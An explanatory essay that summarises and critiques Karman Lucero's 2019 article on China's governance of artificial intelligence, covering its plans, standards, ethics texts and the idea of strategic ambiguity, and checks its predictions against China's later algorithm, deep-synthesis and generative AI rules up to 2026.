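# Karman Lucero's "Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future" (2019) and how its predictions held up

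## What is the article, and what had China done to govern AI by 2019?

*Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future*, by Karman Lucero, is a law-review article on how China's party-state, the system in which the Communist Party directs the government, set out to govern artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared in the fall 2019 issue of the Columbia Journal of Asian Law (volume 33, number 1, pages 94 to 171). Lucero earned a law degree at Columbia and had been the journal's editor-in-chief. Lucero's profile at DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, also lists AI policy work at Microsoft and the Data & Society Research Institute, followed by a fellowship at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center.

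Lucero argues that China's effort to govern AI had so far been more rhetoric than substance, and that vague plans and rules gave the central government extra power in the short run. In the long run, the same vagueness could weaken the institutions it acts through, a process Lucero calls institutional decay.

In the article, "AI governance" covers both officials' policies for controlling or encouraging AI and their own use of it, for instance in predictive policing or in software that monitors court decisions. Lucero does not settle on a definition of AI and uses the term as Chinese officials and others do.

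### Who makes the rules

China's constitution names the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, as the highest organ of state power. The State Council, the cabinet, oversees the ministries. The Party stands above both, controlling the leadership of each government body and running a committee inside it. The state constitution does not mention the Party's top organs, the Politburo and the Politburo Standing Committee.

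Four kinds of document come up again and again in the article, and they differ a good deal in force:

- A law comes from the NPC or its Standing Committee.
- A regulation comes from the State Council, and ministries issue more detailed rules beneath it.
- A standard is a technical or management norm. The Legislation Law of 2000, which sets out the authority of laws, regulations and rules, does not mention standards, and they do not usually bind anyone. Lucero follows the analyst Samm Sacks in holding that they carry weight all the same, because officials rely on them in reviews and approvals.
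- A plan sets goals and dates, mostly for officials. It gives a citizen or a company nothing to enforce in court.

By 2019 China had many plans for AI and a growing number of standards, but no AI law. The September 2018 legislative plan of the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee placed AI in "Category Three", for projects that need more study before drafting begins. Lucero inferred (p. 136) that China would not pass a national AI law for at least the next couple of NPC sessions. In March 2019 a Standing Committee spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that AI regulation was under consideration. Ordinary law applied in the meantime, so Lucero supposes, for example, that a self-driving car has to stop at a red light like any other car.

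### The AI Development Plan

Most of what the article describes goes back to the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 (the AI Development Plan). Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, explained the plan's origins at a State Council Information Office (2017) press briefing the day after its release. In July 2016, Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's scientific academies proposed a major national research programme in AI, and the central leadership quickly took the idea up. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the National Development and Reform Commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan. Several hundred experts, some from companies, took part.

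The plan still reads like a science programme, since most of it covers research topics, industries and infrastructure. Law and ethics come late, in a part on "guarantee measures". The table gives the plan's three-step goals as worded in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | Position in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
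| 2025 | Leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | First AI laws and regulations, and a capacity to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB | A more comprehensive set of laws, regulations and norms |

A trillion RMB was worth roughly 150 billion US dollars in 2017. Lucero points out that the difference between "core" and "related" industries is unclear. This matters because the related figure is about seven to twelve times the core one, so whether China has met the target depends largely on which firms count as related.

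Lucero's account of the legal timetable (p. 128) starts at 2025, but the State Council's plan also called for the first norms and regulations in some areas by 2020. China was therefore not behind schedule in 2019 for lacking an AI law, and the standards and ethics texts of 2018 and 2019 were roughly what the State Council had promised by 2020.

Lucero also complains, mostly fairly, that the plan has few concrete details on how anyone will govern AI. The part on law calls for research into civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, for a system that makes AI traceable and someone accountable for it, and for a code of conduct for designers of AI products. A later passage calls for supervision of both the design of a system and its application, and for tougher discipline over data abuse and violations of privacy. The State Council does not assign these rules to particular ministries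 or say much about their content. It was more definite about autonomous driving and service robots, where it wanted safety rules sooner because the technology was closer to use. Lucero ends up recommending rules for particular uses, so the plan contained at least the beginning of the approach that Lucero finds missing.

### The plans that copied it

Other authorities soon wrote their own plans. In December 2017, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020, which DigiChina translated into English (*Translation*). In February 2018, Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* described a bureaucracy "lurching into motion", following technology companies that had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

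Provinces and cities also issued AI plans. Lucero lists plans from twelve provinces and four cities, says the list is incomplete, and finds that they all use very similar language, with many directly parroting the State Council. Fujian promised more than 50 nationally influential AI businesses, and Sichuan promised 30. Tianjin planned breakthroughs in 100 "key general technologies". Guangdong set a target of 150 billion RMB for its core AI industries by 2025, and Hebei set one of 100 billion RMB by 2020.

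Hebei is not one of China's main technology centres, yet its target for 2020 was two thirds of the national target of 150 billion RMB for the core industry. This supports Lucero's view that many of the figures were displays of loyalty rather than forecasts. Chongqing was a partial exception. It planned to hold AI conferences, which Lucero calls "uniquely more concrete and realizable", though the city also expected the attention to bring in over 100 billion RMB of investment.

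A Tsinghua University report of July 2018 counted at least 845 such documents at the provincial level. Lucero cites the number but considers it a poor measure of success, because the Tsinghua researchers did not assess the documents' contents or effects.

Kai-fu Lee, the investor and author of *AI Superpowers*, took the plans more seriously. Lee argued that they "have teeth" because they come with dates and metrics, and because officials and companies will treat AI as a priority once the central government says it is one. Lucero grants that some money followed. Hubei's plan included 100 million RMB a year of government investment in an innovation centre, and Alibaba pledged 15 billion US dollars for research labs around the world. The Hubei money is better evidence that the plans led to spending. Alibaba announced its programme in October 2017, three months after the AI Development Plan,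 but the article gives no evidence that the plan prompted it.

### The fifteen bodies

On 15 November 2017 MOST held a meeting to start carrying out the AI Development Plan and set up a promotion office for the purpose. USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a short notice from a trade association of American technology companies, puts the number of participating ministries and departments at fifteen. Lucero names them on page 133, and they are of three types:

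- Eight ministries and commissions under the State Council: MOST, MIIT, the ministries of finance, education, agriculture and transportation, the National Health and Family Planning Commission, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which does the state's economic planning.
- Four science bodies: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the National Natural Science Foundation and the Chinese Association for Science and Technology.
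- Three bodies with military links: the Party's office for civil-military fusion, whose parent commission Xi Jinping chairs, and two organs of the Central Military Commission, one for science and technology and one for equipment development.

The list does not include the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and online content, although the CAC later took the lead in writing binding rules for algorithms. It also leaves out the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

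Lucero presents the fifteen as the institutions responsible for regulating AI, but the office looks more like a committee for developing AI that includes some regulators. It existed to promote a plan, and many of its members fund research, carry it out or buy equipment for the armed forces. At the same meeting, MOST chose four companies to host national AI platforms: Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice. MOST's leaders also mentioned risks to employment, ethics and privacy, according to USITO, and members such as the transport ministry and the health commission do regulate fields where AI was coming into use.

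Several other groups existed alongside the office. MOST announced a Strategic Advisory Committee. In *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts 27 members, most of them academics and five from industry. There was also a national standardization group for AI, and an industry alliance with over 240 signatories from government, companies and national institutes. Lucero could not establish how these groups worked together or what each contributed to governing AI.

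### Standards

Most of the documents that dealt explicitly with AI were standards or papers about standards. The first important one was a January 2018 white paper on AI standardization. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under MIIT, oversaw the work, and more than 30 academic and industry organizations took part, according to the introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The appendices to CSET's English version, *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*, list every Chinese AI standard then in force or in preparation.

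In *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) described the white paper as a joint effort by government and industry to shape how the world sets AI standards. Lucero agrees and adds that influence ran both ways, because CESI's recommendations drew heavily on those of the International Organization for Standardization. Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, chaired the international committee on AI standards, which held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018.

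Lucero also treats the white paper as evidence that Chinese officials saw AI as a contest. The white paper does call AI standards a strategic high ground in industrial competition. A principle that Lucero quotes from it on page 111 is weaker evidence of this. Lucero renders the principle as "urgently get ahead, comprehensively take the lead", but admits in a footnote that the sense is uncertain without more context. The Chinese, 急用先行、成熟先上, reads more naturally as a rule about the order of work, under which urgently needed standards are written first and those that are ready are issued first.

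The Personal Information Security Specification, in force from May 2018, mattered more to companies. It covers personal information, data transfers, and how organizations manage data internally, all of which affect AI because developers train their systems on large amounts of data. China had no comprehensive privacy law at the time, only duties scattered across other statutes and a right to sue for invasion of privacy, so this non-binding standard set many of the rules that a statute would set elsewhere. Lucero uses its consent rules, which are strict as written but looser in a drafter's own explanation, as one of the main examples of useful vagueness.

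### Ethics texts

Three sets of ethical guidance followed within a few months in 2019. In May, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, backed by MOST and the city government, released the Beijing AI Principles, which cover research and development, use, and governance. Lucero writes that, like ethics principles from other countries, they are broad, use phrases like "doing good", and do not explain how an agency or company should apply or enforce them. They mention "rights" but do not specify which rights or where people could claim them.

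In June 2019 an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for "responsible AI", among them harmony, fairness, inclusivity and privacy. The eighth, "agile governance", includes respect for "the natural laws of AI development". Lucero asks what those laws are supposed to be, and why the committee assumed there is only one set. In September 2021 a national committee on AI governance followed the principles with ethical norms that set 18 specific requirements for those who manage, develop, supply or use AI, according to the ministry's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021).

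Lucero thinks best of the AI Ethics Risk Analysis Report, which came out first, in April 2019. It was the work of the national standardization group, which China's standards authority had set up in 2018 (CSET 2021). The report discusses particular problems, such as biased or opaque algorithms, data protection, and liability when a system does harm. To address them, it recommends that a company set up a central committee for AI ethics risks, smaller groups under it at different levels of the firm, and a channel for sharing common problems and good practice. The groups could agree on principles, check the company's current practice against them, and then change it. The report also questions whether replacing human decisions with automated ones always makes a system better, which Lucero did not find in the plans and white papers.

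Lucero criticizes the document for not making clear whether its recommendations are rules, standards or just suggestions, so readers cannot tell what happens to a company that ignores them. Lucero also faults it for avoiding legal language. It explains what people "should" be able to expect, never what they have a right to, and it tells companies to follow the relevant laws and standards without naming any.

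Lucero's larger objection is that the report treats political questions about the security and abuse of algorithms as if they had correct answers that the right experts could find. People in different positions will disagree about what counts as abuse. An ethics committee that does its job will sometimes have to tell powerful people no, and the report does not discuss how one could do so in China. On page 168, Lucero proposes testing whether a committee inside a Chinese company could discuss the government's use of AI in Xinjiang, where the state was holding members of ethnic minorities in camps and keeping the population under mass surveillance. If it could not, Lucero sees little point in having one. A standards group had no power to give committees that freedom, so the criticism applies less to the report than to the political system it was written for.

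## Why did Lucero expect vague AI rules to strengthen the state first and weaken it later?

Lucero starts with the term "AI," which has no settled meaning (pp. 96–101). Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, has compared it to a "salad bowl" of different disciplines. The consultancy Eurasia Group calls it a "blanket term" for techniques that make existing processes smarter. A law on "AI" could therefore cover nearly everything that runs on software without specifying what anyone must do. Lucero compares a rule that AI must be ethical to a rule that people must be good (p. 97).

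Calling software AI also does not settle who is responsible for the harm it causes. If a self-driving car causes a crash, a court could treat its software as the manufacturer's product and make the manufacturer pay, or as the owner's tool and make the owner pay (p. 99). Legislators can avoid this problem by defining AI for a single statute, as they do with other loose terms. Lucero's claim that AI laws could come to regulate "everything and nothing at all" (p. 100) therefore holds only for laws that leave the term undefined, since its meaning then depends on whoever enforces them.

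### Who is winning?

Lucero reads the AI Development Plan as announcing a contest that China would win (pp. 101–113). Lucero argues that a government that controls the definition of AI can also choose how to measure who is winning, but takes no position on whether countries really are in such a contest.

The article's example is a disagreement over who was ahead (p. 112). Kai-fu Lee sorts AI into four fields: internet services, business, perception (such as face recognition) and autonomous machines. Lee put China ahead, or nearly ahead, in all of them except business. Jeffrey Ding's index for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre then at Oxford, gave China 17 points and the United States 33, where 100 would mean that one country controlled all AI. Ding averaged each country's percentage share of the world total for four things that drive AI development:

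| Driver | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | 17 | 33 |

Ding calls this a "rough-guess measure". It gives the four drivers equal weight, and the data score simply counts mobile phone users. Someone who thinks data matters most can bring China level, but only by giving data about five times the weight of each other driver. (Ding writes "over four times", but the scores in the table work out at about 5.2.)

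Lee was judging applications and Ding was mostly counting inputs, so both could be right, and the example does not quite show that definitions decide the winner. Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* reports a talk in which Lee said China had taken the lead, and notes that Americans held most AI patents. Evidence can settle much of the disagreement once people say what they are measuring. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, challenged the idea that China would excel at putting AI to use, citing limited adoption of earlier information technology, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. The State Council's loosely defined targets for "related" industries are a better example for Lucero's argument.

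Lucero also compares an industry claim about privacy with public opinion. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in March 2018 that Chinese consumers were more willing to give up personal data for convenience. Yet in a survey by China Central Television and Tencent Research, almost 80% of respondents thought AI threatened privacy (pp. 109, 113).

### Control over the companies

Defining AI would give the central government little power if it could not also direct the companies that build it. Lucero quotes a Chinese saying, "the mountains are tall and the emperor is far away", about local officials who ignore the central government. The leadership hoped that data and algorithms would let it bypass those officials and collect information directly from the people (p. 115). It needed the technology companies to do this, and Lucero describes its growing control over them. Officials pressed companies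 to sell the state small stakes with a board seat (p. 122). Baidu set up a Party committee. After regulators cracked down on the news app Toutiao in 2018, the company promised to hire 4,000 more censors (p. 123).

Lucero writes that "all 2,158 delegates" to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body, now come from technology firms (pp. 121–122). That cannot be right, because the conference also includes representatives of political parties, ethnic and religious groups, and many professions. The headline of the newspaper story behind the claim says only that technology entrepreneurs had replaced property tycoons as advisers. The argument does not depend on the number, because the evidence from inside the companies is more direct.

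A slightly more important citation error appears on page 125, where Lucero names the National Security Law of 2015 as his first example of a vague statute but cites the law on state secrets in the footnote. His description, which mentions diplomatic, economic and technological secrets, seems to fit the state secrets law better. Other statutes can still support his point, such as the National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations and citizens to support "intelligence work" without clearly defining it.

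### Strategic ambiguity

Lucero uses "strategic ambiguity" to mean the central government's ability to oversee agencies and companies through vague laws (p. 144). A company that cannot tell what a rule requires will ask an official first, or do more than the rule demands. Several agencies may enforce the same rule, each with its own reading. The central government can later decide which reading was correct and punish officials and companies that guessed wrong, without ever having to admit a mistake itself.

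Lucero's main example is the Personal Information Security Specification, a 2018 privacy standard (pp. 140–146). Its text requires companies to get explicit consent to collect sensitive personal information, but Hong Yanqing, one of the drafters, said that implied consent was enough. The Cybersecurity Law, which gives the standard legal backing, does not define consent. A company that relied on implied consent could therefore follow the drafter's intent and still be in trouble with an agency that read the text strictly.

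The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the explicit-consent rule covers sensitive information, while the passage on implied consent on page 141 is about data collection in general. Even so, a company would have to judge which of its data were sensitive, and an agency could disagree.

Lucero also finds conflicting requirements in China's laws (pp. 142–143). The E-Commerce Law requires companies to delete users' data and also to keep data for government investigations. Under the Cybersecurity Law, companies need consent to collect personal information, but the government can demand information about their users. Lucero calls this a catch-22 and expects companies to respond by guessing what will please the government.

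Such conflicts are fairly ordinary. Banks in many countries have to delete customers' data under privacy law and keep transaction records under rules against money laundering. They can do both because the rules specify which records to keep and for how long. Complying is harder for Chinese companies to the extent that officials can ask for almost anything in the name of security.

The privacy rules restrain the state much less. Two 2015 laws, on national security and terrorism, allow the government to collect any information for public welfare or national security (p. 141). Lucero concludes that Chinese privacy law amounts to a state monopoly over the legitimate use of personal information, and predicts that AI law will follow the same pattern (p. 142).

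The word "strategic" suggests that someone planned the ambiguity, which Lucero does not establish. Drafters may have chosen vague principles because rival regulators could not agree on clear ones, and Lucero leaves open whether the rivalry or the vagueness came first (p. 135). The argument works either way, since the centre can exploit ambiguity it did not design. But if the vagueness comes from rivalry, the centre will find it harder to remove once it starts doing damage.

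### Institutional decay

The damage comes later because the central government relies on the same nervous officials and companies to tell it what is happening. Fear makes people obey at once, but the government may not notice the loss of honest reports until something fails. Lucero defines institutional decay as growing complexity, ambiguity and costs that stop institutions from sharing information and dividing up tasks (p. 153), and describes several ways AI policy could speed it up.

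**Unreliable information (pp. 153–155).** Chinese officials already smoothed statistics to help their careers, and think tanks filtered the advice they gave leaders on the trade war with the United States. Success in AI is easy to exaggerate because nobody has defined it.

**Political pressure (pp. 155–157).** The anti-corruption campaign had investigated 2.7 million officials and punished more than 1.5 million. Many officials responded by doing as little as possible, which the leadership then began to treat as a kind of corruption. Ambitious AI targets gave them another way to fail. The pressure also discourages warnings. Lee suggested that Chinese technology leaders said little about job losses because they might see nothing to fear, but Lucero answers that raising the subject could be risky for them.

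**Confused mandates (pp. 157–159).** The fifteen bodies behind the AI Development Plan had no clear division of work. If someone hacked a self-driving car and caused a crash, the case could involve transport, cybersecurity and national security officials at once (p. 135). An agency might regulate too much to get noticed, or too little to avoid holding back a favoured technology. Courts are unlikely to sort this out, because judges face the same political risks.

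The end point is chaotic ambiguity (p. 169), where officials and companies spend so much effort guessing what the centre wants that they ignore real problems. The vagueness then no longer benefits anyone.

### How far the evidence goes

Much of this evidence is not about AI. The anti-corruption campaign and the smoothed statistics show that Chinese institutions had problems before AI policy could have made them worse. Lucero also notes that street protests rose from 10,000 in 1994 to 120,000 in 2008 (p. 160), but those figures end nine years before the AI Development Plan. Showing that AI policy was adding to the decay would require comparing agencies before and after the plan, or comparing AI with fields that had no such plan.

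The most relevant evidence is about the state's own use of AI (pp. 162–163). A system called Zero Trust searched more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption among officials, and one of its researchers admitted it was poor at explaining its conclusions. The Supreme People's Court was considering software that would warn of "abnormal judgments" by comparing a judge's decision with similar cases. Both systems could plausibly make officials and judges more timid, but in 2019 Lucero could only infer how they would react.

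Lucero hedges many of the predictions with "might" or "could" and sets no date for the "long run", which makes them hard to refute. Some findings would still count against them:

- Regulators settle who is responsible for what.
- Companies can find out what a rule requires before anyone punishes them.
- Local officials report AI projects that failed.
- Courts hear complaints about algorithms.

Overcompliance alone would be weak evidence of whether ambiguity is strategic or chaotic. Lucero counts it among the benefits of strategic ambiguity, but it would be just as common under chaotic ambiguity. The two differ in whether the central government still gets accurate information and can correct its mistakes.

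Scholars seem to have written little about the article, though several have since given different accounts of the same system. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe China as alternating between control and growth depending on how it views its own technology and economy. A government that keeps changing course is still responding to events, which fits poorly with steady decay. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, see the fragmented laws and standards as a way of adapting, citing autonomous driving and finance, where local experiments grew into national standards. Lucero, by contrast, thought that officials were becoming too frightened to experiment (pp. 155–156).

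The legal scholar Zhang (2024) is closer to Lucero in expecting trouble. Zhang worries that lenient regulation will lag behind the technology and lead to accidents. According to a University of Cologne summary of the paper, top policymakers may notice harms too late to reverse them. Lucero shares this worry about what leaders know, but blames unclear rules and political fear more than leniency.

### Do the plans "have teeth"?

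Lee's claim that the AI plans "have teeth" is the main opposing view in the article. Lee argues that a clear goal from the centre lets ambitious officials prove themselves, and cites high-speed rail as a plan that produced results (pp. 131, 154). Lucero replies that a railway project is finished once the line is built and the trains run, while "developing AI" could lead in many directions (pp. 154–155). Officials who don't know what success looks like have reason to exaggerate it. Ding makes a similar point about incentives: a local leader probably loses nothing by missing an AI target, but might be promoted for hitting it (p. 161).

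Even the railways are a mixed example. Lucero notes that the state rail operator owed about 3.8 trillion RMB because much of the high-speed network ran at a loss (p. 105). Officials can prove that they built a line even if they can't show it was worth the money. Other technology plans did worse. Lucero cites Triolo and Goodrich for the view that China's 2008 plan for the "internet of things", meaning everyday devices connected to the internet, petered out in a "regulatory abyss" (p. 150).

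Lucero is less fair to analysts who took the AI Development Plan seriously. On page 158, Lucero borrows Creemers, Triolo and Webster's description of the plan as a "Santa's List" of wishes. But they also wrote, in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, that it contained "real signals and measures worthy of attention". Later evidence supports Lee on industrial policy. ITIF (2024), an American think tank, found that state funds and financial aid were proving effective at supporting promising AI companies. State investment can build an industry without making its rules clearer, so Lee can be right about investment and Lucero about regulation.

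### The comparison with the United States

Lucero contrasts China's national plans with American institutions' scattered responses to algorithms (pp. 164–166). California was about to treat many gig workers as employees. Maine required officials to disclose any algorithm they used to audit human services for fraud. Apple and Microsoft had fought the federal government over access to data. Lucero knew of no civil case in China in which a person had sued over the unfair use of an algorithm.

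Some of the American examples are weak. One is a Washington State law that prescribes an algorithm for calculating education spending per student, which sounds more like a budget formula than AI. Lucero criticizes loose use of the term "AI" elsewhere in the article, but relies on it here by describing these examples as algorithms that "could be considered" AI.

New York City's algorithm task force turned out worse than Lucero could have known. The city created it to recommend how agencies should share information about their automated decision systems and help people harmed by them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its report that November, but its recommendations were only advisory. Its members never agreed on what an automated decision system was, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019),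 a critical account by an advocacy group. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) reported that the task force had failed to get even basic information about the systems in use.

The task force had an undefined subject and agencies that would not share information, two of the symptoms Lucero associates with decay in China. The difference is that people then criticized the process publicly. WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses* reports that Meredith Whittaker, a former member, said publicly that the city had stonewalled the task force and that the report "could have been written without a task force". The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, published a critical shadow report in December. The episode is poor evidence that American institutions govern algorithms well, but it supports Lucero's narrower point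 that people outside the government can challenge it openly.

### The Great Leap Forward

Lucero's most dramatic comparison is with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to overtake other countries in farming and industry (pp. 169–170). Officials who feared for their careers reported 375 million tons of grain for 1958, roughly three quarters more than the later estimate of about 215 million. Local furnaces produced steel that was mostly too crude to use, and one of the worst famines in history followed.

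Lucero seriously doubts that AI governance could lead to famine, and accepts that output figures may be harder to fake today. His comparison is about incentives. Officials then reported what their superiors wanted to hear, and AI gives officials now more room to do the same because it is harder to measure than grain.

That much is reasonable, but the analogy suggests a greater danger than the argument supports. False harvest figures killed people partly because the state relied on them when it took grain from villages. Inflated figures for a province's AI industry may lead to wasted public money, but they do not deprive anyone of food. AI companies also have customers and foreign competitors, who can find out whether a product works regardless of what the local government reports. A closer parallel would be a safety problem that officials hide because the technology is politically important.

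### The four recommendations

Lucero closes with four recommendations (pp. 170–171):

1. Government agencies should avoid the phrase "AI" and regulate specific uses and their effects on people. They should also be wary of treating AI as a contest between countries.
2. They should build institutions that can enforce the rules, and make sure companies are able to put the rules into practice.
3. China's leaders should stop political ambition from overriding institutional procedures, and companies and civil society should feel safe discussing the consequences of AI.
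4. Western observers should avoid exaggerating China's AI capabilities, and should read its plans in the context of its political system.

The advice to regulate specific uses is the easiest to follow, and it makes sense even to someone who doubts the prediction of decay. It would not remove strategic ambiguity, though, because a rule can cover a single kind of software and still impose vague duties on developers.

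The third recommendation is much harder. If Lucero is right, vague rules and cautious companies are useful to China's leaders now, while the damage comes later and may fall on someone else. Lucero does not explain why the leaders would give up that advantage before the damage became obvious.

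## Did the rules and the regulators develop as Lucero expected?

Since 2019 China has issued a series of binding rules on particular uses of AI, but it still has no general AI law. Lucero correctly expected that there would be no general law, but was less accurate about who would write the rules and how clear they would be.

### The AI law

Lucero's safest prediction was that China would pass no national AI law "for at least the next couple of NPC sessions" (p. 136). The full NPC, which meets once a year, has met seven times since the article appeared and has not passed such a law.

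In June 2023, China seemed close to having an AI law. The State Council announced that it would start preparing a draft to submit to the National People's Congress (NPC) (Sheehan, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Two groups of academics then published competing drafts (McLellan, Leung and Qu, *Regulating AI in China*, 2024). The State Council listed the draft law again in 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only "advancing legislative efforts" for AI's healthy development, according to a summary by the news service MLex (2025). NPC delegates kept proposing an AI law, but the committees' reports for 2025 contained no meaningful news of one (Changhao, *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*).

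In May 2026 the State Council became more ambitious again and promised to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation. The NPC Standing Committee, China's legislature, was more cautious. Its legislative plan for 2026 lists 34 bills for review, none of them an AI law, and puts AI among the preparatory projects that legislators will take up if circumstances allow. This is a small step beyond AI's "Category Three" status in 2018, because officials are now supposed to be drafting legislation as well as studying it.

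One of the 34 bills is a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. Under the State Council's 2025 plan, the revision would include provisions on intelligent driving, so self-driving cars, which Lucero used as an example, may get their own statutory rules before AI in general does.

The latest promise came on 3 November 2026 from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head there, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) on the news site ifeng. Companies would get transition periods and could test products under supervision in industry-specific "sandboxes". They would also have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The article doesn't mention a published draft or a date for a vote.

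The AI Development Plan called for the first AI laws and regulations by 2025, and China met that goal only on a generous reading. By the end of 2025, China had several binding rules on algorithms, and legislators had added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. But the detailed rules came from ministries and agencies, which rank below the NPC and the State Council.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, presents the delay as a strategy. In an interview in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi says that China regulates separate fields first and will write a single law once conditions are ripe. He says a comprehensive law written too early could end up as empty principles, which is close to Lucero's objection. Zhi's slogan is 急用先行、成熟先立 (urgent rules first, ready ones first). Lucero read a nearly identical phrase in the 2018 white paper as a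 call to get ahead of other countries.

Zhi's account is plausible, but it makes the process sound more orderly than it was. The State Council announced a draft law in 2023, which it probably wouldn't have done if everyone had agreed to wait.

### The regulators

Lucero's second prediction was that the fifteen bodies behind the AI Development Plan might compete for control, because they had "no clear delineation of AI responsibilities" (pp. 135, 157–158). Most of the important rules instead came from an agency outside the fifteen, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

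| Rules on | Issued | Signed by the CAC and |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | MIIT, the police ministry, the market regulator |
| "Deep synthesis" (synthetic text, images, audio and video) | November 2022 | MIIT, the police ministry |
| Generative AI | July 2023 | The planning agency, MOST, MIIT, the education and police ministries, the broadcasting regulator |
| Labels on AI-generated content | March 2025 | MIIT, the police ministry, the broadcasting regulator |
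| Human-like companion services | April 2026 | Four other agencies |

Sheehan attributes the CAC's rise to the early rules' focus on online content, which the agency was already responsible for controlling. In 2017 the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms, rather than editors, were choosing what people read. Deepfakes raised a similar worry.

The CAC also found a way to work with its rivals. It first brought its concerns to the Party's Central Committee. Once the leadership approved a subject for regulation, the CAC wrote the draft, often with experts from think tanks under MIIT or MOST. Other agencies signed the final version, which gave them a stake in it and brought in their enforcement powers.

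MOST, which had called the meeting of the fifteen, ended up with a smaller role. It kept research policy and ethics but did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis. MIIT signed both, and Sheehan expected it to matter more as regulation reached industrial uses of AI. The planning agency signed the generative AI rules and, as its November statement shows, now speaks publicly about AI legislation, as do others. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks in September 2026.

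Some legal scholars describe China's AI regulation as centralized under a single agency. That is roughly right for online content, and nearly the opposite of what Lucero feared. It is less accurate for other fields, such as cars and finance, the two that Wang and colleagues studied, which have their own regulators. Sheehan doubted that the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved to such fields or to frontier research.

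There is little evidence that regulators fought over AI. Sheehan calls China's ministries a "fractious and highly competitive group", but this describes how they behave in general. It is easier to find overlap in what they regulate. MOST's 2023 measures on ethics review cover algorithms that can mobilize public opinion, and companies must register much the same category of algorithms with the CAC. Officials had evidently noticed the overlap and tried to manage it, because the measures let a project skip a second review by outside experts if another regulator's approval already covers ethics.

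Lucero was therefore right that the mandates were unclear, but so far this has not set off the damaging contest Lucero predicted. The division of work is still unfinished. In the Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin of Peking University's law school says an AI law should set out clearly who decides what.

### A monopoly over legitimate use?

Lucero's third prediction was that AI law would follow privacy law and build "a monopoly on the legitimate use of AI as defined by the state" (p. 142). This meant both that the state would decide which uses are proper and that it would not accept the same limits itself.

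The first claim is largely true of the rules on AI content for the public. The 2021 rules require companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand to reflect government priorities. Deep synthesis must "adhere to the correct political direction" and may not be used to produce fake news. Generative AI content must reflect "core socialist values".

Companies must also show regulators how their systems work. The 2021 rules created an algorithm registry for systems that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Developers report how they trained the algorithm and on which data, and assess the system's security. The public sees a limited version of the filing. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for one app because each algorithm counted separately.

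The 2025 labelling rules added requirements for visible marks and for hidden marks in a file's metadata, which platforms must check. The 2026 rules on companion services extended regulation to private conversations. They cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction and treat emotional dependence as a separate risk, according to a University of Cologne commentary. A December 2025 draft would have required security assessments for services with a million registered users and reminders for users who had chatted for two hours.

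Much of this regulation has little to do with ideology. The rules on recommendation algorithms restrict unfair price discrimination and protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Users can switch off personalized recommendations, delete the tags used to generate them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. The protection for workers followed public anger over the dangerous conditions that journalists and academics had documented among food delivery riders.

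Sheehan uses cases like this to describe a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event creates a problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue over solutions, and the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into rules. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules in detail, partly because state media did not credit him with them. That evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with the fact that many provisions started outside government.

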